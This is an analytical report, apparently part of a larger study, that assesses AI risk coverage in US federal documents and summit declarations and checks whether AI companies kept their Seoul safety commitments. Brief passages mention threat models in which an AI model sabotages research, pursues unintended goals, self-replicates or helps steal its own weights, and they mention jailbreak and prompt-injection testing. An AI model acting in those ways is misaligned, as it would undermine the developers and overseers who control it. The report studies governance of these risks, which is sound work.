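Careful readers can disagree about legal wording. For *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people independently classified 87 requirements of the EU's AI Act. In one category, agreement was 0.46 for one pair and 0.77 for another, where 1 means perfect agreement.

Plain percentages of agreement can be misleading when a risk is rare. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

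κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of documents on which two coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each score. Suppose two coders each find multi-agent risks in 9 of 684 documents, but never in the same document. They still agree on 666 documents, or 97%, because neither found those risks in them. They would also agree on about 97% by chance, so κ is about −0.01, and the high agreement is no evidence that they can recognise the risk consistently.

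The pilot's comparison on six documents has a similar weakness. In a collection where 9 of 684 documents mention multi-agent risks, a random sample of six has only an 8% chance of including at least one of the nine. The comparison may show that the model scores common risks well, but it probably provides little evidence about rare ones. The MIT team is still validating the model systematically, and meanwhile corrects it through spot checks.

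Coders also need a rule for settling disputes. For *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a study of which AI risks insurers cover, three people coded each item separately, discussed any disagreement, and chose the more conservative score if they still could not agree. They used language models for research but gave them no vote. A conservative rule guards against overstating coverage but makes gaps look larger, so critics who use one should report how many scores it changed.

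### Breadth and depth in American documents

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used the map's scores for 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposals as well as laws in force. They measured coverage in two ways. Let N be the number of documents, M the number that mention a risk at all, and G the number with good coverage of it. Then:

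breadth = M / N

depth = G / M

For security weaknesses and attacks, M is 332 and G is 73. Breadth is therefore 332/684, or 48.5%, and depth is 73/332, or 22.0%. The next table compares these figures with those for some other risks.

| Risk | Mentions (M) | Good coverage (G) | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 332 | 73 | 48.5% | 22.0% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 | 39.0% | 40.1% |
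| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 | 38.2% | 27.2% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 | 5.6% | 44.7% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 | 1.3% | 11.1% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 | 0% | Undefined |

More documents mention attacks on AI than any other risk on the list, so Thacker's complaint about the Bletchley Declaration doesn't extend to American policy as a whole. But more than three-quarters of the documents that mention attacks cover them only minimally. Hung and colleagues describe documents that call for agencies to plan for security weaknesses but set no criteria for assessing them. The Seoul ministers did list criteria but did not say who should use them.

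Multi-agent risks are nearly absent from the documents, and their depth of 11.1% depends on one document. A second document with good coverage would raise it to 22.2%, about the same as the figure for attacks, so breadth is more reliable than depth for a rare risk.

The full map shows a similar pattern. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists security weaknesses and attacks first among the risks covered by the most documents, and AI welfare and multi-agent risks as the two covered by the fewest. This is not independent confirmation, because federal documents make up most of the map and the same model scored them. The researchers suggest that officials write more about risks that fit established legal concepts, such as security and privacy. Multi-agent risks are new and technical, and it is often unclear who is responsible for them.

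### Comparing coverage with expert concern

A low count, such as 9 documents out of 684, is a problem only if the risk deserves more attention. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

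The experts judged five risks the most severe over the next five years: dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Neither attacks on AI nor multi-agent risks were among them. But the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 5% or more for every risk on the list, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Their definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion.

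Together, the two studies suggest that power centralisation is a clearer gap than either of Thacker's subjects. The experts rated it among the most severe risks, but only 21 of the 684 documents mention it and only one covers it well. Competition law may fill some of that gap without being counted, since AGORA leaves out most laws that do not specifically address AI.

The experts' probabilities warrant caution. Many of the experts specialise in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists may be more worried than AI experts in general. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Almost four-fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America, so its priorities may not match those of most countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

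Hung and colleagues made a different comparison, between how vulnerable experts think a sector is and how often documents discuss it. Experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5. If v is that rating, and s is the share of documents on the risk that also mention the sector, the gap is:

gap = (v − 1)/4 − s

For finance and fraud, Hung and colleagues report a rating of 5, or "extremely vulnerable", and a share of 20%, which gives a gap of 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Their appendix swaps the definitions of fraud and of weapons and cyberattacks, so the 20% may be the share for weapons and cyberattacks instead. Finance had the largest overall gap of the 14 sectors.

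They then repeated the comparison with depth included, replacing s with √(s × d), where d ranges from 0.1 if no document has good coverage to 1 if all do. If half the documents on a risk mention hospitals but none has good coverage, the coverage value falls from 0.5 to √(0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.22. On this measure, finance and health care had the largest gaps.

The size of a gap means little by itself. Experts rated most sectors as at least moderately vulnerable, and nobody expects every document on fraud to discuss banks, so most gaps are positive by design. Banks and hospitals must also follow many general rules that AGORA excludes. Hung and colleagues use the gaps to rank areas for investigation, and the method can't support stronger conclusions.

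### Errors and missing documents

The language model tends to find too much coverage, especially in documents with a lot of general language about governance. This matters most for rare risks. If the model wrongly found a mention in 1% of the documents without one, it would produce about seven false mentions of multi-agent risks, out of a reported total of nine. For attacks, it would produce about four out of 332. Correcting this error would make mentions of multi-agent risks even rarer, so the finding that they are rare holds. The breadth of 48.5% for attacks may be somewhat too high.

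Most of the mapped documents are American, federal and in English, so the map gives little information about policy in China, India or Brazil. It also misses some legal protections, such as EU data protection law, because AGORA leaves out most general laws.

Every document also counts equally, so a narrow bill that never passed has the same weight as a major executive order. The scores measure how much attention a document gives to a risk, not whether it reduces that risk. The security agencies' 2023 guidelines would surely be rated "good" for their coverage of attacks, but they did not prevent the break-in at Cline.

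### Scoring the four government texts

This report uses the same method and the three-point scale to score the main government texts from the summits at Bletchley, Seoul (the ministers' statement), Paris and New Delhi. The scores below are this report's own, not MIT's.

| Text | Attacks on AI | Multi-agent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Minimal | None |
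| Paris statement, 2025 | None | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | None (disputed) | None |
| **Breadth** | 1/4 = 25% | 0/4 = 0% |
| **Depth** | 0/1 = 0% | 0/0, undefined |

The Seoul ministers score "minimal" on attacks because they named them but attached no specific measure. They score "none" on multi-agent risks because "the broader system" they mention around a model need not include a second agent. Depth for multi-agent risks is undefined rather than zero, because depth is measured only across documents that mention a risk, and no document here mentions this one.

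The New Delhi score for attacks can be disputed. The text recognises the importance of "security in AI systems", which is almost the name of the category, so a coder could reasonably choose "minimal". The case for "none" is that a document has to address the risk itself, and this one names no weakness or attack. Changing the score to "minimal" would double breadth from 25% to 50% and leave depth at zero, so a critic could report that either a quarter or half of the summit texts mention attacks without misquoting any of them.

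Weighting the texts by their signatories makes the dispute matter even more. The Bletchley declaration had 29 signatories when it came out, and the Seoul ministers' text had 28. The Canadian copy of the Paris statement lists 60, and the Indian ministry's copy of the New Delhi text lists 92. These totals include organisations such as the EU. Seoul accounts for 13% of the 209 signatures, but if New Delhi also counts as a mention, the share rises to 57%.

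Depth is just as sensitive to a single judgment. If a coder considered the Seoul ministers' list of criteria detailed enough for "good", depth for attacks would rise from 0% to 100%. With only four texts, publishing each score with the wording it is based on is better than relying on the percentages. In the federal study, by contrast, one disputed document changes breadth by less than 0.2 percentage points.

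### Measuring the strength of a commitment

Coverage scores do not show whether a government has to do anything. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed three measures that do, each of which can be high or low regardless of the others:

- **Obligation** is how far a commitment legally binds those who made it. It is highest for unconditional legal duties and lowest where the parties explicitly state that they do not intend to be bound.
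- **Precision** is how clearly the text defines what they must do. At the bottom of the scale are commitments so vague that nobody can determine whether a state has complied.
- **Delegation** is how much authority they give to others, such as a court that settles disputes or an agency that monitors compliance.

The Seoul ministers' sentence on attacks, under which criteria "may include" robustness, is low on obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is low because the statement is not legally binding and "may" makes the criteria optional. Precision is low because the ministers named a subject but no action, so no government could break the commitment. Delegation is low because the ministers gave no outside body the job of interpreting the sentence or checking what governments do. Abbott and colleagues rank arrangements of this type, such as the G7 and the balance of power, just above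 anarchy.

Suppose the ministers had instead written that each government would have experts attack every frontier model for 40 hours before its release and would publish the results. Obligation would still be low, but precision would be high. Abbott and colleagues' best-known example of this combination is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a fairly precise agreement on European security that its signatories deliberately made legally non-binding. Governments can be specific about what they intend to do without creating a legal duty to do it, so the lack of legal force does not explain why the summit texts are so vague.

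Precision is especially useful when no court can interpret a text, because governments then decide for themselves what their vague promises mean. But a precise commitment can still demand very little. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and might slow down for a sign telling them to drive slowly, but not for a speed limit of 55.

These measures also show how a weak text can lead to a stronger one. In 1985, governments agreed on a binding but vague convention to protect the ozone layer, and two years later they added the much more precise Montreal Protocol. This somewhat supports Stuart Russell's hope that countries can build on their New Delhi promises, although the ozone convention, unlike the summit declarations, was already legally binding. Still, Abbott and colleagues think non-binding declarations can shape what states expect of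 each other and eventually lead to firmer agreements.

### A scorecard that includes enforcement

In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 laws, company policies and declarations, including the Bletchley Declaration, against 29 risks on a single scale for coverage and enforcement. A score of 0 means no mention of the risk, 1 a mention, 2 specific provisions, and 3 provisions with enforcement, such as audits or penalties. The average of the 609 scores was 0.64. When Franklin grouped the risks into eight broader categories, 58% of the scores were 0, 30% were 1, 10% were 2 and 2% were 3.

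In Hung and colleagues' terms, 42% of Franklin's grouped scores are mentions and 12% are mentions with provisions, which gives a depth of about 29%. Hung and colleagues found a depth below one-third for more than half of the risks they studied. The two studies used different documents and lists of risks, so their agreement is useful evidence that governance texts mention risks much more often than they set out measures against them.

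Franklin's scale usefully reserves its top score for enforceable rules, while MIT's scale does not separate these from detailed advice. Franklin also scored vague preamble language no higher than 1, and published the excerpts and reasoning behind the scores so that others could challenge them. But only one person scored the texts, so there is no measure of agreement between scorers. Franklin chose the 21 texts partly for their prominence, and a different selection could have given a different average.

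The average is the weakest part. The step from silence to a mention counts as much as the step from provisions to enforcement. Averaging also gives low scores to narrowly focused texts. A law with enforceable rules on four of the 29 risks, and nothing on the rest, would average only 12/29, or 0.41, however well it worked.

Averaging across texts causes a similar problem. If one enforceable law deals fully with a risk and the other 20 texts ignore it, the risk scores 3/21, or 0.14, although people covered by that law may be well protected. For them, the highest score is more informative than the average. Neither figure is much use to people in a country where the law does not apply, and a critic would have to score only the texts that apply there.

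Franklin's conclusion that more voluntary frameworks and declarations would add little also goes beyond the scores, which describe what texts contain, not what happens after governments adopt them. For example, company policies score higher than the AI Act on some technical risks in Franklin's table, but companies may not follow them.

The scorecard also has no suitable category for AI agents that act on their own, as Franklin acknowledges. Franklin wrote in April 2026 that no existing instrument dealt with such agents coherently. About two weeks later, security agencies from five countries published advice on the subject. The scorecard was finished in April and has no row for this advice, which could score no higher than 2 because it isn't binding.

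## Whether governments and companies did what they promised

In Seoul, ministers promised proposals on thresholds and companies promised safety frameworks, both by the Paris summit in February 2025. The deadlines make these promises easier for outsiders to check than most of what governments agreed at the summits.

### The governments' thresholds

Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said in Seoul that companies would set the level of risk above which they would not release a model, while governments would work out where risks become severe. With shared thresholds, a company could not make its model acceptable just by setting itself a high limit.

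The ministers promised very little, however. According to the UK government, they set "the ambition of developing proposals" with companies, researchers and civil society, for discussion before the Paris summit. A single discussion paper would have fulfilled that promise, and nobody promised to publish it.

The statement that governments endorsed in Paris contains no thresholds and mentions no proposals for them. Officials may have exchanged proposals privately, but the public cannot use private thresholds to judge a company's decisions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists a brief on thresholds dated three days before the summit opened. The forum is an association of large AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

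Lawmakers have since told companies to set their own thresholds. Signatories of the EU's code of practice must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, as METR notes. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk. In both cases the company still chooses the thresholds, so two companies with equally dangerous models can set different ones.

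### How many companies published a framework

The last full count is METR's from December 2025, ten months after the deadline. By then, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks: ten of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul, and two of the four that joined later, Nvidia and Magic.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing that METR counts. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, but that summary is not the framework for managing severe risks that the companies had promised. Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A more lenient count that included IBM and Samsung would reach fourteen.

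At least two of the eight, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu), had still not published a framework by 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). At most eighteen signatories had therefore published one by then.

According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but neither had France's Mistral or America's IBM. A company without a framework may still test its models. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese company that did not sign in Seoul, evaluated its models for hacking and self-replication without disclosing the results.

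### What the frameworks contain

In most frameworks, a company makes conditional promises. It names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, decides what test result would show that a model has it, and sets out what it will do in that case. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on how to respond to it.

METR's comparison shows how many companies had written each part of this down by December 2025:

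| Part of the framework | Companies that include it | Share of all 20 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | 11 | 55% |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 45% |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 45% |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 40% |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | 35% |

The Seoul promise requires several of these parts at once, because the companies agreed to set thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model that exceeds them. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment. By this stricter test, six signatories (30%) had put their central promise into a framework.

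Elon Musk's company xAI published specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but removed them from the final version of August 2025. In July 2025, it had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report this example in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which grades all twelve frameworks in detail.

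### Three ways of grading companies

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded companies' written promises. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored each company's framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion. Definite commitments scored higher than phrases like "may consider". One researcher initially scored most criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

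Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. These are low marks against a deliberately demanding standard, since the older industries have had decades to develop their methods. To find out what was already feasible, the researchers therefore calculated a "peer ceiling":

peer ceiling = Σ wᵢ × (highest score any company achieved on criterion i)

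Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose two criteria had equal weight, and one company scored 50% and 10% while another scored 10% and 50%. Each would average 30%, but the ceiling would be 50%. For the real frameworks, the ceiling was 54%, three times the median. A company could reach it by copying the best passage any competitor had published for each criterion.

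The gap was widest in governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

This method gives a company credit for promising an audit, even if it then hires a weak auditor or none. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for each score.

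The available study of company conduct covers an earlier set of promises, the eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. The list of good practices in AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments covers the same eight subjects, including red-teaming and the protection of model weights, and ten companies signed both texts. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point for each question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it did what the question described.

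The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. But a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may protect its weights well and say little about it, which can be sensible if the details would help a thief. Some of the companies also hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

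The Future of Life Institute's index has the broadest scope. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings in six areas, ranging from risk assessment to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best and could weigh the evidence as they saw fit. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

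The institute campaigns on AI risk and chose the headings and the reviewers. It could not verify what the companies said about themselves, and only five of the nine answered its questionnaire.

### Why the grades differ

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Public evidence of conduct | Promises in frameworks | Conduct, promises, governance and harm |
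| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Scoring | 30 yes-or-no questions | 65 weighted criteria | Expert grades, no fixed weights |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | At least 60% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | At least 60% | 20% | C |
| Meta | At least 60% | 21% | D+ |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because they were graded differently. A company that documents external red-teaming of its model can get full marks on a yes-or-no question about it. Under the criteria of Stelling and colleagues, a brief mention of a practice earns only 10% or 25%, because a higher score also requires the company to explain how it will carry out the practice.

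Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind for its framework but much lower in the index. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with describing concrete ways in which its models could cause a catastrophe, and mark Google DeepMind down for wording that leaves it discretion. The index's reviewers also considered matters outside the frameworks, and criticised Meta for its record on children's safety and for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

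A company can therefore quote whichever grade makes it look most responsible. Still, all three studies place OpenAI near the top, and both Stelling and colleagues and the index's reviewers found independent oversight weak even at the leading companies.

None of these grades can replace testing the models by attacking them. Google DeepMind came third of nine in the index, which assessed it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found that model to be one of two that were cheap to jailbreak.

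### Attackers, tools and agents in three frameworks

The companies' Seoul promises cover "models or systems", so their frameworks could in principle address both of Thacker's subjects, jailbreaks and connected systems. Three leading companies partly address jailbreaks but hardly address connected systems.

Jailbreaks are prominent in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as those it first introduced. It also promises red-teaming and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws). But it does not specify how many hours of attack a safeguard should withstand or what rate of successful attacks it would tolerate, and it says it cannot give guarantees against attackers who continually adapt.

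Anthropic has a more testable goal for a later stage, when AI could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. By then, it plans to have an internal red team that is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. An outsider with access to both sets of results could check whether it had met this goal.

None of the four thresholds in the policy concerns prompt injection. One goes beyond testing the model alone to consider the system around it, because it applies to AI that people rely on heavily and that has "extensive access to sensitive assets". But Anthropic's concern is sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely, so an email assistant that leaks a salary file would not meet the threshold.

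OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version METR examined, covers biological and chemical threats, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs "robust and effective safeguards" before release. The definition of the highest biological level includes the use of tools, since a model reaches that level if someone can connect it to equipment and have it make a dangerous biological agent without human help. OpenAI thus treats tools as something that makes a model more capable, but sets no threshold for how easily a stranger can take control of those tools.

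Google DeepMind refers to "models or systems" in version 3.0 of its framework, but defines each critical level by the smallest set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm. The threats the framework covers include harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR's list of the threats that the twelve companies cover omits prompt injection and failures among interacting agents. It also omits splitting a harmful task between models, which Jones and colleagues did.

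Under these three frameworks, no result on prompt injection by itself requires a company to delay a release. Even if an agent failed such a test badly, whether to sell it would remain an ordinary business decision. Companies could fairly answer that they promised frameworks for severe risks, and that they test agents anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI publish results on prompt injection, and the Frontier Model Forum issued a brief on security practices for AI agents in June 2026.

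The frameworks are also unlikely to identify new kinds of system-level risk. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had committed to a process for identifying risks outside its existing categories. All twelve companies scored 10% or less on using red-team findings to revise their account of how harm could happen.

### The promise not to deploy

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This matched its promise in Seoul, where the companies made no exception for what their competitors might do.

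That changed on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0. The policy now separates what the company will do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It promises to delay in one situation, when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but it can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In cases its commitments do not cover, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

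Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if the most careful company pauses and the others do not, the least careful ones will determine how fast AI develops, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. The argument is plausible, but it also suits Anthropic's financial interests, because pausing would lose the company a great deal of money. Every competitor can use the same argument, and if all of them do, none will pause.

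Zhang and colleagues quote METR's policy director, who feared a "frog-boiling effect" in which risk rises gradually without setting off an alarm. One of the index's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise depends on how one reads a sentence near the beginning of the text. It allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve, provided they explain the changes publicly. The promise not to deploy is in paragraph IV, so on a literal reading a company may withdraw it by publishing its reasons, which Anthropic did. On a more natural reading, companies may change their methods but not abandon the commitments' purpose. No court or agency is responsible for deciding which reading is correct.

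Anthropic also added commitments that are easier to check. It promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to hire an outside organisation about once a year to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Outsiders can see whether a report appeared more easily than they could have judged whether risks were below "acceptable levels", the standard in the earlier policy. The company has in effect replaced a demanding promise with several more modest ones. Its safety goals are now public targets, "not hard commitments", and it will grade itself against them.

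The Future of Life Institute finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

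In December 2025, six companies had thresholds and both halting conditions. By July 2026, four of them had retreated. The index does not cover the other two, Microsoft and G42.

Nobody has shown that any of the four openly released a model that its old promise would have forbidden. Anthropic fears a situation in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, but says this has not yet happened. If that is right, Anthropic changed its promise before it became hard to keep.

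Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they could support a slowdown or pause. According to the institute, each would do so only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms.

### Access for outside testers

In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, the press reported delays in giving outside testers access to new models. The companies then agreed in Seoul to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing their models. A company could meet this commitment without giving outsiders any access, by explaining that none of them take part.

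Access has nevertheless grown. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and the companies provided access and usage credits for this work. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further by announcing embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working within the company. They can examine models that the public never uses, which matters because a company's staff may work with a powerful model long before its release.

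The index's reviewers had identified this period as a blind spot in July. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how external testing relates to internal use, and it said the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". If a model could help an employee steal its weights, or sabotage the company's research, a test just before public release would come too late.

Outside testers can have access to a company's models without being independent of the company. The institute notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer outside testers payment, and that other companies disclose little about whether testers can publish freely. METR, which tests several companies' models, also worked with Anthropic on the first framework and keeps the public list of other companies' frameworks. This experience makes it useful, but its reputation is tied to the frameworks and it needs the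 companies' cooperation to do its work.

Anthropic's policy contains unusually detailed rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success should not depend entirely on continued work from companies like Anthropic. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the company's board receiving it, with redactions only for legal reasons. They may publish their criticism if they do not reveal confidential information.

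Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. For other reports, Anthropic says it will work towards outside review, though a trust that helps oversee the company can also demand one.

### Whether the promises changed anything

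Supporters of voluntary promises can point to a case where a framework worked as intended. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for weapons-related capabilities. As its policy required, Anthropic better protected the model's weights and made the model harder to jailbreak. Without a threshold chosen in advance, the company could more easily have treated the uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

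This is good evidence that a framework can affect a decision. It is weaker evidence that the summits had an effect, because Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, eight months before the companies signed in Seoul, and METR had proposed the idea the same year. The Seoul summit may have spread an existing practice, and the number of frameworks in METR's comparison grew from three in August 2024 to twelve at the end of 2025.

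Comparing signatories with other companies does not show whether signing led companies to publish safety frameworks. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, seven signed in Seoul, and five of those have published a framework. The other two, DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not sign and have not published one. Signing may explain this difference, but so could chance. If five frameworks were distributed at random among the nine companies, there would be a one-in-six chance that neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba received one. Nationality explains the difference at least as well as signing does, because both companies are Chinese and the three Chinese companies that did sign had not published a framework by December 2025.

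Companies that already planned to write a framework had the least reason to refuse to sign. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which the six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. The forum's influence could explain this, but so could the members' larger safety teams and greater public exposure.

There is a stronger case that the promises helped lead to laws. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the frameworks informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York. California's law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Legislators were able to require companies to write such documents partly because several companies had shown it was possible.

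Legal requirements also make it harder to tell why companies act. The institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. They may have been keeping the commitments they made in Seoul, preparing for regulators, or both.

Fining companies for breaking promises they write themselves could encourage them to promise less. Anthropic now addresses legal requirements such as California's in documents separate from its voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues found its first compliance document, from December 2025, less comprehensive than the voluntary policy then in force. This does not show that fear of fines made the legal document narrower, but regulators have reason to watch for that effect.

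Wang and colleagues suggest that each company signing future commitments could publish a report six months later on what it had done to keep each promise. The report could also state what the company was doing before it signed, so that outsiders could tell new measures from old ones. The companies in Seoul promised transparency about how they carried out their commitments, but they did not promise to compare their measures with what they were doing before.
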